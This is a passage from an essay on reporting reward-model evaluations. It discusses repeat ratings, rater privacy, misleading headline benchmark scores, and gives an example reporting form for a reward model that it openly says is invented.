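Having raters judge some items twice added little to the budget in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, and the number of repeats a developer needs doesn't grow with the dataset. If raters change their answer 20% of the time, 400 repeats spread over many people give a confidence interval for that rate of about 4 percentage points either way. Getting people to return is harder than paying them, so the developer should arrange the second session when recruiting.

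Collecting many votes per pair costs more, but only a test set needs them. Twenty-five votes on each of 300 pairs would cost $3,750 at 50 cents per vote. The training data can have one vote per pair, which lets the developer cover more prompts.

Rater privacy is a stronger objection. A long list of one person's preferences may reveal political or religious views, and adding age, occupation and town could reveal who the person is. But separating the kinds of variance requires knowing only which votes came from the same person. Parkinson and colleagues gave each browser session a random code and collected almost no personal information. A session code can't link a person's repeat votes on different days, so a developer who wants to link them needs a lasting code and should store it apart from names and payment details.

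Some analyses are impossible without rater identifiers. One of Inoshita's datasets lacked them, so Inoshita could not separate careless labels from real ambiguity in that dataset.

Random codes may also be more useful than demographic details. In the two datasets that Maurer and colleagues analyzed in full, no demographic trait or attitude had a clear effect on its own once the model included a baseline for each rater. Users still need demographic information to judge whom a pool represents, but totals for the whole pool are enough.

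Another objection is that users will read only one number. They probably will, and benchmarks encourage it. Malik and colleagues' headline score is an unweighted average over six kinds of task. Two models in their 2025 results, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Claude Opus 4, both scored 76.5. INF-ORM scored 96.4 on safety and 74.1 on factual accuracy, while Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5 and 82.7. A company choosing a model for medical questions would want to see those separate scores.

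The abstract of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 72.8% accuracy but doesn't mention that this figure covers only 291 clear preferences out of the 821 judgments that passed the quality checks. The paper explains the restriction later, but many readers will see only the abstract.

Developers can put the limit in the headline. "69% of votes, where 74% is possible" is nearly as short as "69%" and much harder to misread. A fixed form helps with the rest, because readers can see any line a developer leaves blank.

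### A completed form

Everything in this form, including the reward model, is invented. Ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry for Larkspur-RM 1.2 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Headline | Predicts 69% of single votes (66–72%), where a shared standard could reach 72–74% |
| Pool | 1,260 English-speaking adults in Canada and Ireland, minus 60 who failed two attention checks |
| Training votes | 10,000 pairs with 5 votes each; no removals for disagreement |
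| Test votes | 300 pairs, all judged by the same 40 people, who supplied no training votes |
| Repeats | 30 of the test pairs, by all 40 people, two weeks later |
| Disagreement | Two raters: 34% (31–37%). One rater's repeats: 16% (13–19%) |
| Between-rater share of variance | 53% (43–62%) |
| Test pairs with a majority below 60% | Facts and code: 10%. Writing and advice: 35%. Borderline requests: 45% |
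| Do disagreements move together? | Partly: 6 of the 40 people were in the minority on more than half of the pairs, usually because they preferred shorter answers |
| Predictions and vote shares | Predictions of 70–80% correspond to an average vote share of 66% |
| Resampling the 40 people | The majority's choice changes on 7% of pairs on average; version 1.2 beats 1.1 in 88% of samples |
| Dates and instructions | Votes from March 2 to April 10, 2026; guidelines version 3, attached |
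| Privacy | Random rater codes; demographic totals only |

A company that wanted to use this model in a writing assistant could see that raters were closely divided on about a third of such prompts. It could also work out from the repeats that personal models might predict up to 91% of votes, compared with at most 74% for any shared standard. That would be a good reason to test personalization, starting with answer length.
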